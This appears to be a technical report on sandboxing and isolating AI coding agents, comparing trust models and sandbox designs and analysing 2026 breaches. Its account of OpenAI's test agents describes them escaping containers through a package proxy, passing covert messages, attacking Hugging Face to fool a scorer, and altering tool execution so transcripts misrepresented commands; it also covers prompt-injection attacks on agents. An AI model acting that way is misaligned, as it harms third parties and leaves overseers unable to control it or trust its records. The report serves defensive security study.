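In a May 2026 study, Pirch and colleagues tested four assistants. The oldest, OpenClaw, had its first commit on 24 November 2025, and the newest, NemoClaw, on 14 March 2026. Vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years, so most of the flaws in a six-month-old harness may not have been found yet. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's weak security partly to its immaturity. For example, its security audit detected one risky programming construct only if the code used a particular layout.

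Frequent releases keep adding new code, and AI tools probably write much of it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. The figure is not specific to harnesses, but developers of coding agents probably use them at least as much as other developers do.

Estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure vary widely:

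| Study | What it examined | Share with a security weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's suggestions for security-sensitive tasks | About 40% |
| Wessling | Code samples from various AI models | 45% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files in public repositories that were attributed to AI tools | 12.1% |

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites the first of these results and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) the other two. Much of the gap probably arises because the studies examined different code. Pearce and colleagues picked tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, while ordinary files often contain nothing security-sensitive. The 12.1% also covers only weaknesses that an automatic tool can detect. Wessling found no improvement in newer and larger models, which is discouraging, but models have changed a lot since the earliest of these studies.

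None of the three percentages has a comparison figure for human code on the same tasks, so they do not show that AI writes worse code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that two experiments with programmers who used AI assistants reached partly conflicting conclusions. It also notes that such research mostly examines suggestions or newly generated code, not complete changes that a project has accepted. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites evidence that Copilot's code tended to be less complex than human code and might therefore be easier to repair.

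The amount of code may matter more than its quality. If AI lets a team write three times as much code with half the defect density, the team still adds 1.5 times as many defects. Less careful review would raise that number. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites work by Ji and colleagues that describes developers trusting generated code too much and skipping critical review.

Tests offer less reassurance if an agent writes both the code and the tests. About 60% of repositories that adopt coding agents contain test-related work by agents. An agent that misunderstands a permission rule may write both the wrong check and a test that expects it. People make this mistake too, as OpenClaw's test for usernames shows. But repeated runs of one model tend to find the same bugs, so a model's review of its own code probably adds less protection than a second person's review would.

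### Does the trusted computing base include the model?

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the sandbox, the store of secrets and the index of private documents. Yet it also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before it runs. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) puts the model outside the TCB. The model only proposes actions, and a policy engine with fixed rules decides which ones to carry out.

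Dehghantanha and Homayoun's position is more consistent than it sounds, because tampering with a model is a different problem from the model's ordinary unreliability. The weights need protection because an attacker who replaces them can defeat every safeguard that relies on the model's behaviour. The output also needs checking, since even intact weights can produce a harmful command.

Experiments can partly answer whether security depends on the model. Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on OpenClaw and on IronClaw, a similar assistant designed for security, with different models in the same harness. Four of the 16 attacks did not apply to IronClaw.

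| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw, of 16 | Successful attacks on IronClaw, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, but in OpenClaw the number of successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds when GPT-5.5 was used instead of Qwen. The model's refusals provided much of OpenClaw's protection in practice, even though its developers may not think of the model as part of the trusted computing base. The count of 5 successes with GPT-5.5 is probably too low, because the researchers made little effort to adapt their attacks to the models that refused.

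Relying on a model's refusals is risky because an attacker can keep trying. In 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues described the model as a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and gave the example of a model that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can learn from their failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper from an overlapping group, treats the model as untrusted and as a potential attacker of the TCB.

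A designer who includes the model in the trusted computing base (TCB) has to protect its weights and prompt from tampering, test its behaviour and accept a component that nobody can verify. Counting lines of code does not help, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. A designer who excludes the model needs other code to check every action it proposes. That code joins the TCB and needs a policy precise enough for a program to apply. A program can apply "do not write outside this directory", but "do not share sensitive information" requires somebody or something to decide what is sensitive.

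Sharma and Shah allow other models to make such judgements, for instance by classifying data, but count those models as outside the TCB, arguing that fixed rules enforce their decisions. But if a classifier labels a secret as public, the fixed rules will release it. The classifier is therefore part of the TCB by the usual definition, and so is any second model that approves commands or translates a user's request into permissions. A model is outside the TCB only for policies that the surrounding code can enforce whatever the model does.

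### Should a sandbox treat its agent as an adversary?

Multikernel Technologies, which develops Sandlock, argues that agents are not adversaries and that microVMs solve the wrong problem. The case for this view is that most damage involves no attacker. Instead, an agent with real credentials misreads its task or takes an overconfident shortcut. It doesn't need to break out of the sandbox to do harm, because the source code and passwords it could damage or leak are already inside.

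*The Sandboxing Manifesto* starts from the opposite premise, that "An agent is untrusted code", and accepts only isolation enforced by hardware virtualization. It cites a benchmark from the security company Edera in which agents escaped Docker containers in roughly half of 18 scenarios. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* argues that there is reason to distrust an agent even without malice, because an agent working for an authorised user may keep looking for another path when one is blocked.

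Most products could not meet the manifesto's standard, under which nothing is a sandbox if the host kernel is in the trust path. This standard rules out containers and gVisor. Read literally, it would also rule out the usual microVM on Linux, which depends on the host kernel too.

Multikernel's own research also covers more hostile code than the company's slogan suggests. Wang, who works for the company, and Zheng assume that the sandboxed process may run code that an attacker has influenced, such as a package's installation script. They exclude flaws in the host kernel, which they trust along with the supervisor and the harness. Sandlock should therefore stop a malicious package that tries to read the user's keys, but not one that exploits the kernel.

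In return, Sandlock starts quickly. Wang and Zheng report about 6 ms, compared with roughly 100 ms for Firecracker, 200 ms for gVisor and 300 ms for Docker without root privileges. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would spend 9 seconds of every minute waiting for Docker and 0.2 seconds waiting for Sandlock. This advantage mostly disappears if one sandbox lasts for a whole session. Cloud Native Now describes Docker's own product for agents as using one microVM per session.

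An agent's motives are a poor basis for choosing a sandbox, because third-party packages run in the same environment and the agent cannot guarantee that they are safe. Agents can also cause a breach without an outside attacker, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the more useful goal of blocking prohibited actions whatever their cause.

Multikernel's argument is stronger as advice about where to start. On a single-user laptop, a microVM that contains the user's passwords and shares the project directory with the host doesn't prevent the most likely kinds of harm. Removing the passwords would help more. In a cloud service that runs many customers' agents on one machine, a single kernel flaw could expose all of them, so stronger isolation should come first.

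### How far the operating-system analogy holds

Pirch and colleagues argue that operating systems solved many of these problems long ago. They match each part of an agent to a part of an operating system, but several of the matches are loose:

| Part of the agent | Counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | It can take a stranger's text for its own user's instruction |
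| Harness | Kernel | Tools often run with the same rights as the harness |
| Tools | System calls | Extensions can add tools or replace them |
| Skills | Programs | A skill is a description, and the model decides what to run |
| Context | Memory | Text from all sources shares one space |

Their attack results give the analogy some support. IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all had sandboxes, a defence borrowed from operating systems, and only 2 of the 15 attacks on those sandboxes succeeded. None of the three isolated users, sessions and skills from one another as an operating system isolates processes, and 11 of the 13 applicable attacks on that weakness succeeded. The analogy correctly pointed to a missing defence, but nobody in the study built and tested it.

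Keeping data separate within an agent may be hard to do without making the agent less useful. An operating system can keep processes apart because most of them never need to see each other's memory, but an agent's context is meant to combine information from many sources. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, and passing summaries between contexts. A summary could still carry a malicious instruction or leave out a useful detail.

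*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) objects that an operating system runs deterministic processes, while an agent may behave differently in two identical runs. This is less of a problem for Pirch and colleagues, because they compare the model to a user, and users are unpredictable too. The paper's objection about interfaces is more serious. Every standard system call has defined arguments, results and error codes, so a kernel can check a request completely against its rules. A tool that accepts any shell command, or any message to a colleague, has no comparable definition.

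Even a precise interface may carry too little meaning for a security decision. A kernel can block a program from opening a file, but it cannot detect whether an email contains a trade secret. Conventional systems divide this work between layers, so the kernel controls access to files and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. Agents often lack such intermediate layers and turn a general request directly into clicks and commands.

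Christodorescu and colleagues describe one attempt to restore a layer, a sandbox for browser agents called ceLLMate. It checks the messages that the browser has to send to a website to carry out the agent's actions. Each message describes the action, such as posting a comment or deleting a project. A rule about mouse clicks would be useless, because the effect of a click depends on the page. ceLLMate needs each website's developers to explain what the messages mean, so it cannot protect the agent's user on a site whose developers have not done so.

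## Which components failed in the sandbox breaches of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a package proxy, a service that downloads software packages so that sandboxes don't need their own internet connection. Researchers also found serious flaws that year in Claude Cowork, Docker Sandboxes and Daytona, three products that run agents in sandboxes. Most of the failures were in services and settings that connected a sandbox to something more powerful. None of the accounts describes a break in a hypervisor.

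### The package proxy at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program by exploiting a specific vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the containers got their packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and for months OpenAI had given many containers the same credential for it.

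Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents that were supposed to work alone could therefore leave messages for one another, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

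Artifactory also had vulnerabilities, at least four of them previously unknown. One, in an old function for renewing access tokens, gave administrator rights to callers who should not have had them. Another let agents use Artifactory's internet connection for their own requests. Two more were in the code that handles container images and Ruby packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), which appeared before OpenAI's report, treats the token flaw as part of the July escape. OpenAI says the token flaw was used in June and attributes the escape to a different flaw.

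Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI then took it offline and built a new copy that blocked the vulnerable functions and had no shared credential for new workloads.

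The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. Repairing the known flaws made little difference because the agents could still contact a complex program that was connected to the internet.

Some containers failed too, but this helped the agents less. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got through only by exploiting Artifactory. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to root access on the machine beneath it. The same day, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster run by Kubernetes,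 a widely used system for managing containers.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also escaped their containers and replaced part of the system that runs tool calls. A transcript could then show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of this, all of them small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. The two accounts seem compatible only if those records differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

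At Hugging Face, the main component that failed was a service that opens datasets uploaded by the public. Its worker processes held credentials for the company's production systems while handling these untrusted files. Agents ran code on 41 of these workers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator or host-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access and replacing stolen credentials.

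The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login. Modal says its isolation held. But the agents used the internet connection of the customer's container to relay requests to Hugging Face, so keeping them inside the container did not stop the attack.

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July. The company required such research workloads to run in microVMs. It at first denied them all outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. MicroVMs address the kind of kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July, but they would not have closed the route through Artifactory, which agents could also have contacted from a microVM. OpenAI also reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog and plans two independent layers of network controls around high-risk code.

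OpenAI has also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and believes the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues could not check this estimate because their agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and planned repairs.

### The shared disk in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product in which an agent works on a user's files. On a Mac, it can run the agent in a Linux virtual machine, and the user chooses which folders to share. In July, The Hacker News reported a flaw that researchers at Accomplish AI had found and named SharedRoot. Cowork mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine with read and write access. Only the guest's root account could access this mount, and the agent ran under an unprivileged account with a seccomp filter. But a recently disclosed flaw in the guest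 kernel let the agent become root and then read and change any file that the logged-in user could, including files with cloud credentials.

The hypervisor worked as intended in this case. But the mount made the guest kernel part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for any policy that protects the user's files, although the guest kernel is normally outside the TCB.

The mount adds 13 expected vulnerabilities in the guest kernel, by the illustrative estimate used earlier for a container. Any of them that gives the agent root privileges might expose the files, so the virtual machine would protect them little better than a container would. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI makes the related point that fixing this kernel flaw helps only until someone finds the next one.

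Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to The Hacker News. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running agents in the cloud by default, but people who run them locally are still exposed. Accomplish AI said about 500,000 users were affected before a patch. The mention of a patch conflicts with the rest of the article and probably refers to the new default.

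### Proxies that handle credentials

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps the user's keys for outside services on the host. According to PCQuest, a proxy there handles authentication, so code in the microVM never holds the keys. This protects a key only if the proxy sends it to the right service.

A researcher at the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy in Docker Sandboxes could send a user's key for a service to an attacker's server. Users can install third-party kits, which configure an agent and the services it uses. When a user approved a kit's access to a service, the product recorded the permitted destinations for the key. But the proxy did not enforce that record, according to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). A modified kit could therefore make the proxy send the key to the attacker without asking the user for approval again.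 The flaw did not break the microVM's isolation.

The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations. An attack would have worked only if the user had already approved the service and then launched the modified kit. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reported that a theft would have been hard to notice because the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request.

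The flaw is rated medium severity, at 5.6 out of 10. The score includes no harm to systems beyond the vulnerable product, although a stolen GitHub key could expose a company's private source code.

Two other flaws in Docker Sandboxes, both published in June, were also in code that enforces network rules. The list of permitted destinations did not cover DNS, the system that looks up internet names, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). Docker Sandboxes also blocked ICMP, another kind of network traffic, when it created a network but not after a restart, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026). In all three cases, the code on the host applied a sensible rule to only some traffic or only at one moment.

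Daytona had a different credential problem in April. When its proxy passed a request to a sandbox, it also forwarded the credential of the account that had launched the sandbox. Anyone who stole the credential could have used all of that account's permissions, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes, and their activity would have looked ordinary in the logs. Less than five hours after receiving the report, Daytona (2026) had changed the proxy to remove the credential.

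### Size, privilege and connection

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations that left access open. An agent can get out of such an evaluation without exploiting a software flaw, so a smaller or formally verified hypervisor wouldn't help.

| Case | What failed | What it was allowed to do | Kernel or hypervisor boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, 8–13 July | Package proxy | Reach the internet and serve many agents | Root in the virtual machine did not give internet access; no hypervisor break described |
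| OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | Linux kernel beneath a container | Control the whole machine | Kernel broke; no hypervisor break described |
| Hugging Face | Dataset service | Use production credentials | Agents gained root on a host; no kernel or hypervisor flaw described |
| Claude Cowork | Mount of the Mac's file system | Read and write the user's files | Guest kernel broke; hypervisor held |
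| Docker Sandboxes | Credential proxy | Add the user's keys to requests | Held |
| Daytona | Proxy in front of the sandbox | Forward the account's credential | No break described |
| Evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Access settings | Determine what agents could reach | No break needed |

The kernel failure of 19 July best fits the argument about code size. Linux is huge, thousands of its flaws are public, and OpenAI was running a version with one of them. Size also mattered in Cowork, but only because the mount made the guest kernel's flaws dangerous to the host.

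Artifactory is harder to classify because the accounts give no line count for it. However, its flaws were spread over several functions, so each additional function gave the agents more to attack. GitLab points out that a client that only downloads packages never needs the token-renewal function, so part of Artifactory's attack surface was unnecessary for the agents' legitimate work.

Halving the size of the hypervisor would have prevented none of the breaches in the table. The Docker and Daytona failures could have happened in a program of a few hundred lines, since one missing check or one header that should have been removed was enough. Those proxies were dangerous because they handled credentials and dealt directly with the sandbox. GitLab concludes from the Hugging Face breach that an agent that can take over a service on its list of permitted destinations gains whatever access that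 service has. Pillar Security's *One Docker socket to rule them all* similarly argues that people should judge a sandbox by the privileged services it can contact, as well as by the system calls it blocks.

### Breaches that nobody reports

The lack of hypervisor breaks in these cases is only weak evidence that such breaks are rare. If a third of all sandbox breaches involved the hypervisor, four random cases would include no hypervisor breaks about 20% of the time. The OpenAI, Cowork, Docker and Daytona cases are also not a random sample. An agent that finds an easy way out has no reason to attack the hypervisor, so the hypervisor's flaws go untested.

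Hypervisor breaches may also be harder to detect. An attacker who controls the host can alter the logs kept there, and has a reason to keep a valuable flaw secret.

Even a conspicuous breach can take a long time to recognise. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and OpenAI closed that route for good only after 20 July. Four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

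Configuration problems can also go uncounted because vendors do not always accept them as vulnerabilities. Pillar Security reported that three coding tools could reach Docker's privileged control service. One vendor paid for the report but declined to issue a CVE because the user has to explicitly permit the connection. The Gemini CLI team replied that it had already documented the risk. A search of the CVE catalogue would miss such cases, as well as settings left open in an evaluation.

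The evidence on the Hugging Face breach also comes largely through OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' review covered 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the kernel failure of 19 July, so the information about it comes mainly from OpenAI.

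### Configuration or capability?

Some people blame the escape from OpenAI's sandbox on poor configuration. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder accepts that the models are good at hacking, but argues that many sandboxes are so badly built that escaping one proves little. He says a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome.

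The agents did not need a vulnerability to start exchanging messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests while they could still reach the proxy. GitLab recommends limiting such a proxy's outbound connections to the package registries it serves, which would have made taking over this one much less useful.

But Artifactory's flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have removed them by installing updates or following published advisories. The agents exploited at least four of them in under three weeks, which is strong evidence of the agents' capability. The Coder executive himself mentions an unknown flaw in the proxy. He also describes the proxy as running inside the sandbox, while OpenAI describes it as a shared service outside the sandbox.

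The two explanations are compatible, because the agents' skill got them into the proxy and OpenAI's configuration determined what they could do from there. As models get better at finding flaws, a connection that was once a reasonable risk can become a mistake even if its configuration stays the same.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, calling the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from its coding product Codex cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still leave seven, and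 all the other agents may be able to use what one discovers.

Better configuration also depends on privileged code that works as configured. The Coder executive recommends scoring each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4, with a 4 for designs that keep the protected resource out of the sandbox altogether, such as microVMs and credential proxies. The credential proxy in Docker Sandboxes could send a user's keys to an attacker, even though the product also used microVMs and would seem to earn a 4 for both isolation and credentials.

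## How can the privileged code around an agent be reduced?

The flaw in Docker's credential proxy shows that protective code can fail like any other code, so it makes sense to look for what can be removed before adding more. Engineers can remove code the agent doesn't need for its work, remove authority from the code that stays, or split one powerful program into several weaker ones. They can also put a second boundary of a different kind around the agent, though this always adds code.

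### Removing code

The best code to remove is code that legitimate tasks rarely or never use, such as token renewal in OpenAI's package proxy or the device for creating virtual machines in Arrakis's default guest. Removing it has almost no downside. Removing more eventually breaks legitimate tasks, as Zhu and colleagues found when they switched off the network.

Sandlock, the process sandbox of about 7,000 lines, leaves out most of what a container runtime contains. It has no images or virtual networks, and it needs neither root nor cgroups. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js and two common build and test tools in it unmodified, after granting each tool access to its temporary directories. They have not yet tested a wide range of other tools.

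Sandlock's resource limits are weaker because it leaves out cgroups. It limits memory by counting what a program requests, which misses some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for a buggy program that takes too much memory, but recommend cgroups against one that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel. Sandlock also depends on recent kernel features, so it won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12.

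### Removing authority

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the rights of MCP servers, which currently inherit all of their user's rights. Each server would have a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs. These are chosen from fewer than 20 permissions, such as reading files or making outgoing connections, adapted from those of Android phones. The user then fills in the details, such as which directory or website the server may access. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved directories and environment variables, and a firewall blocks connections to any address the user has not approved.

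A language model wrote manifests for 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83% of the servers need outgoing network access, 74% need to read files and 49% need to write them. If the manifests are right, about half of the servers normally run with permission to change the user's files but don't need it.

Bühler and colleagues checked the generated manifests in two ways. First, they sent 96 to the servers' developers, who accepted 17 and rejected 4. The paper's 80.9% accuracy is based on only these 21 verdicts, so the true figure could be from about 58% to 95%. Second, they compared the model's manifests with 48 they wrote by hand. These matched on 96% of individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely, so about two in five would need a correction.

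The kind of error matters for security, because a missing permission stops the server from working, while an unnecessary one gives it access it doesn't need. The paper reports 23 missing permissions and 6 unnecessary ones. However, it also reports lower precision (0.94) than recall (0.96), which implies that unnecessary permissions were more common.

In tests with 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections, AgentBound stopped all the attacks in eight, some in a ninth, and none in the other five. It blocked a Google Maps server that secretly sent its requests to a different address. It could not stop an attack from a time-telling server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The transfers went through another server that had permission to make them, so they broke no rule.

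AgentBound is vulnerable at start-up because it downloads and installs the server's package before it switches on the firewall. A malicious installation script could presumably then send out anything the container already holds. Installing the package in an empty container first would prevent this. The containers slowed servers only slightly, adding between about 90 and 430 ms to start-up and less than a millisecond on average to each later operation.

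Credentials can be limited in time as well as in scope. HashiCorp Vault, a program that can issue short-lived credentials, works with NVIDIA's OpenShell, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. Expiry gives little protection against code that uses the token immediately, or that stays in the sandbox and collects each replacement.

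Rules that limit an egress proxy to certain internet addresses are often too broad. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a permitted one. Sandlock can therefore also restrict web requests by site, path and method, which can let an agent read from a service without writing to it. Applying these restrictions to encrypted traffic requires a more powerful proxy that can decrypt what programs in the sandbox send, and those programs must accept a certificate that lets it do so.

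### Splitting one powerful program into several weak ones

Sandlock has the kernel enforce any rule that can be settled before the program starts. For files, network ports and communication between processes, it uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up some of its own access. A seccomp filter blocks other dangerous system calls. The supervisor handles only calls whose safety depends on details that emerge during the run, such as a connection to a named website or a file change that the user may want to undo. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

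This division keeps much of the hostile input away from the supervisor. If the policy restricts only which ports a program may use, the kernel handles ordinary connections without the supervisor. If the policy names particular websites, every message passes through the supervisor. This raised the median time for a short exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible increase compared with the time a language model call takes. Sandlock correctly handled all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks of permitted and forbidden actions. This confirms that the rules work, but nobody in the study tried to attack the supervisor.

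Sandlock can also split the agent's task into stages. One stage may read private data but have no network access, while another has network access but receives only what the first stage passes to it. An attacker who takes over the second stage still cannot open the private files. The separation does not cover the content passed between stages, so a compromised stage can still feed misleading data to the next. Someone also has to divide the task so that no stage needs all the access.

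OpenShell, the runtime on which NemoClaw is built, splits the management of sandboxes in a similar way. The table follows NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*.

| Part | What it may do | How the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Store policies, control access to credentials, create and delete sandboxes | Through the supervisor |
| Supervisor, one per sandbox | Start the agent with reduced rights, add credentials to approved requests | Directly |
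| Policy proxy, one per sandbox | Forward or refuse network traffic | Directly |
| Compute driver | Tell Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine runtime to create a sandbox | Through the gateway |

In NVIDIA's design, the gateway delivers credentials and the supervisor adds them to requests. The design has no separate credential broker, a program whose only job is to use credentials on an agent's behalf. An undated preview of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* instead described the gateway as having the general task of brokering requests.

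With this split, an attacker who takes over one supervisor gets the credentials of one sandbox, but not the right to create containers on the host. But the supervisor has an authenticated connection to the gateway, so the gateway must treat its messages as possibly hostile. Restrictions on files and processes stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, while network rules and credentials can change as the agent works. Being able to change them is convenient, but an attacker can try to exploit it.

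How well the supervisor is protected depends on where it runs. According to the documentation, it runs inside each sandbox, with the agent as its restricted child process. NVIDIA's product page describes it as outside the agent's workload. Both descriptions may be true if "workload" means only the agent's own processes. But if the supervisor and the agent share a container, they also share a kernel, and one kernel flaw could give the agent every credential the supervisor holds.

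NVIDIA tested part of the system by having agents try to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. According to Biometric Update, the test had twelve sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about proposed policy changes and wrongly approved one that would have allowed writing. OpenShell then rejected the resulting policy, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is only one case of a second check catching the first one's mistake, and it comes from the vendor's own test. The proposal was also malformed, so OpenShell might have accepted a well-formed version.

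### Adding a boundary of a different kind

Two similar boundaries often fail together. A container inside another container shares its host kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. A microVM around a container adds a second kernel and a different kind of barrier.

The built-in sandboxes of the main coding agents do not provide this second kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies the sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build as relying on the host's kernel or on a programming language's runtime. Prasakis does not claim that they are always weaker. Seatbelt, the macOS feature that several sandboxes use, shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it, and he leaves the comparison with microVMs to future research.

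Prasakis built SideKernel to run Claude Code in a Linux microVM on a Mac. Its VMM uses Apple's virtualization software, and a small Rust program in the guest connects the shared files. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credential to requests. The credential is inside the microVM only briefly, if the user first logs in from there.

SideKernel's design trades some security for ease of use. It shares the current directory with the microVM, so the agent can change or destroy anything in the project, including settings that an editor may later run on the Mac. It also makes every network port that a guest program opens available on the Mac, so a malicious program could offer a fake service there. Its network setting allows either all connections or only those to Claude's official address. Nobody has formally reviewed its security, and a Linux guest cannot run native Mac applications.

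Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes NVIDIA's optional Sentry design, in which a separate network processor monitors agents from outside the host and, according to NVIDIA, can quarantine one within milliseconds. An agent that took control of the host would not automatically control this processor. But Sentry can act only on behaviour it recognises as forbidden, and a stolen key sent through a permitted service may look like normal work.

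### Why most users run no sandbox

A sandbox protects only the people who use it. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently ran them in an isolated environment. Of the other 42, seven had stopped and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it, 31% knew of no good option and 26% did not think it was worth the effort.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were setting up tools and logins again and getting network connections to work, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. These complaints explain several of SideKernel's accepted risks, since sharing the project directory and automatically opening ports remove these difficulties.

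The survey was informal, and respondents came largely through Prasakis's professional and university contacts. A third of them worked in cybersecurity, so he expects sandbox use to be lower among ordinary users. But seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was enough. If all seven had it switched on, the share of respondents with some isolation would rise to 49%.

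A weaker sandbox can prevent more attacks than a stronger one if it is easier to use and more people adopt it. Suppose one sandbox stops 95% of attacks but only 38% of users adopt it, while another stops 60% and 80% of users adopt it. If all users face the same attacks, the first prevents 36% of attacks overall and the second 48%. A vendor that wants to reduce total harm should therefore turn on a moderately strong sandbox by default before perfecting one that few people will install.

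### When does another layer help?

Every protective layer described so far is privileged code. Sharma and Shah's design for an agent operating system includes the policy engine, permission checks, sandbox controls and audit system in its trusted computing base. A developer who adds all of these may have to trust more code than before.

OpenShell shows that the concern is practical. NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* calls the OpenShell gateway "credential-storing", which makes it an attractive target. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that a release on 27 October 2026 prevented gateways from starting unless the operator had configured authentication, so earlier versions could apparently run without it. A release a week later replaced libraries that had known vulnerabilities.

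Adding a layer lowers the risk if an attacker has to break both the new layer and the existing one, and if the two fail independently. With a 20% chance of breaking the existing layer and a 10% chance of breaking the new one, an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking both. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw in something they share, such as the host kernel, the attacker's total chance rises to about 7%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared part, so improving either layer would hardly help.

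The layer can raise the risk if an attacker can achieve their goal by attacking it alone, for example by tricking a proxy into misusing a key. Let p be the chance of breaking the existing boundary, q the chance of breaking the new one on the way through, and d the chance of success by this direct route. If all three are independent, the total chance is

1 − (1 − pq)(1 − d).

This is lower than p, the original risk, only if

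d < p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With p at 20% and q at 10%, the new layer helps if d is below about 18%. If the existing boundary is much better, with p at 2%, the limit falls to 1.8%. A proxy that improves a weak sandbox could therefore make a strong one worse.

A credential proxy is usually safer than keeping the key in an environment variable, where hostile code can almost certainly steal it once running. Even Docker's flawed proxy was probably safer, because an attack depended on what the user did.

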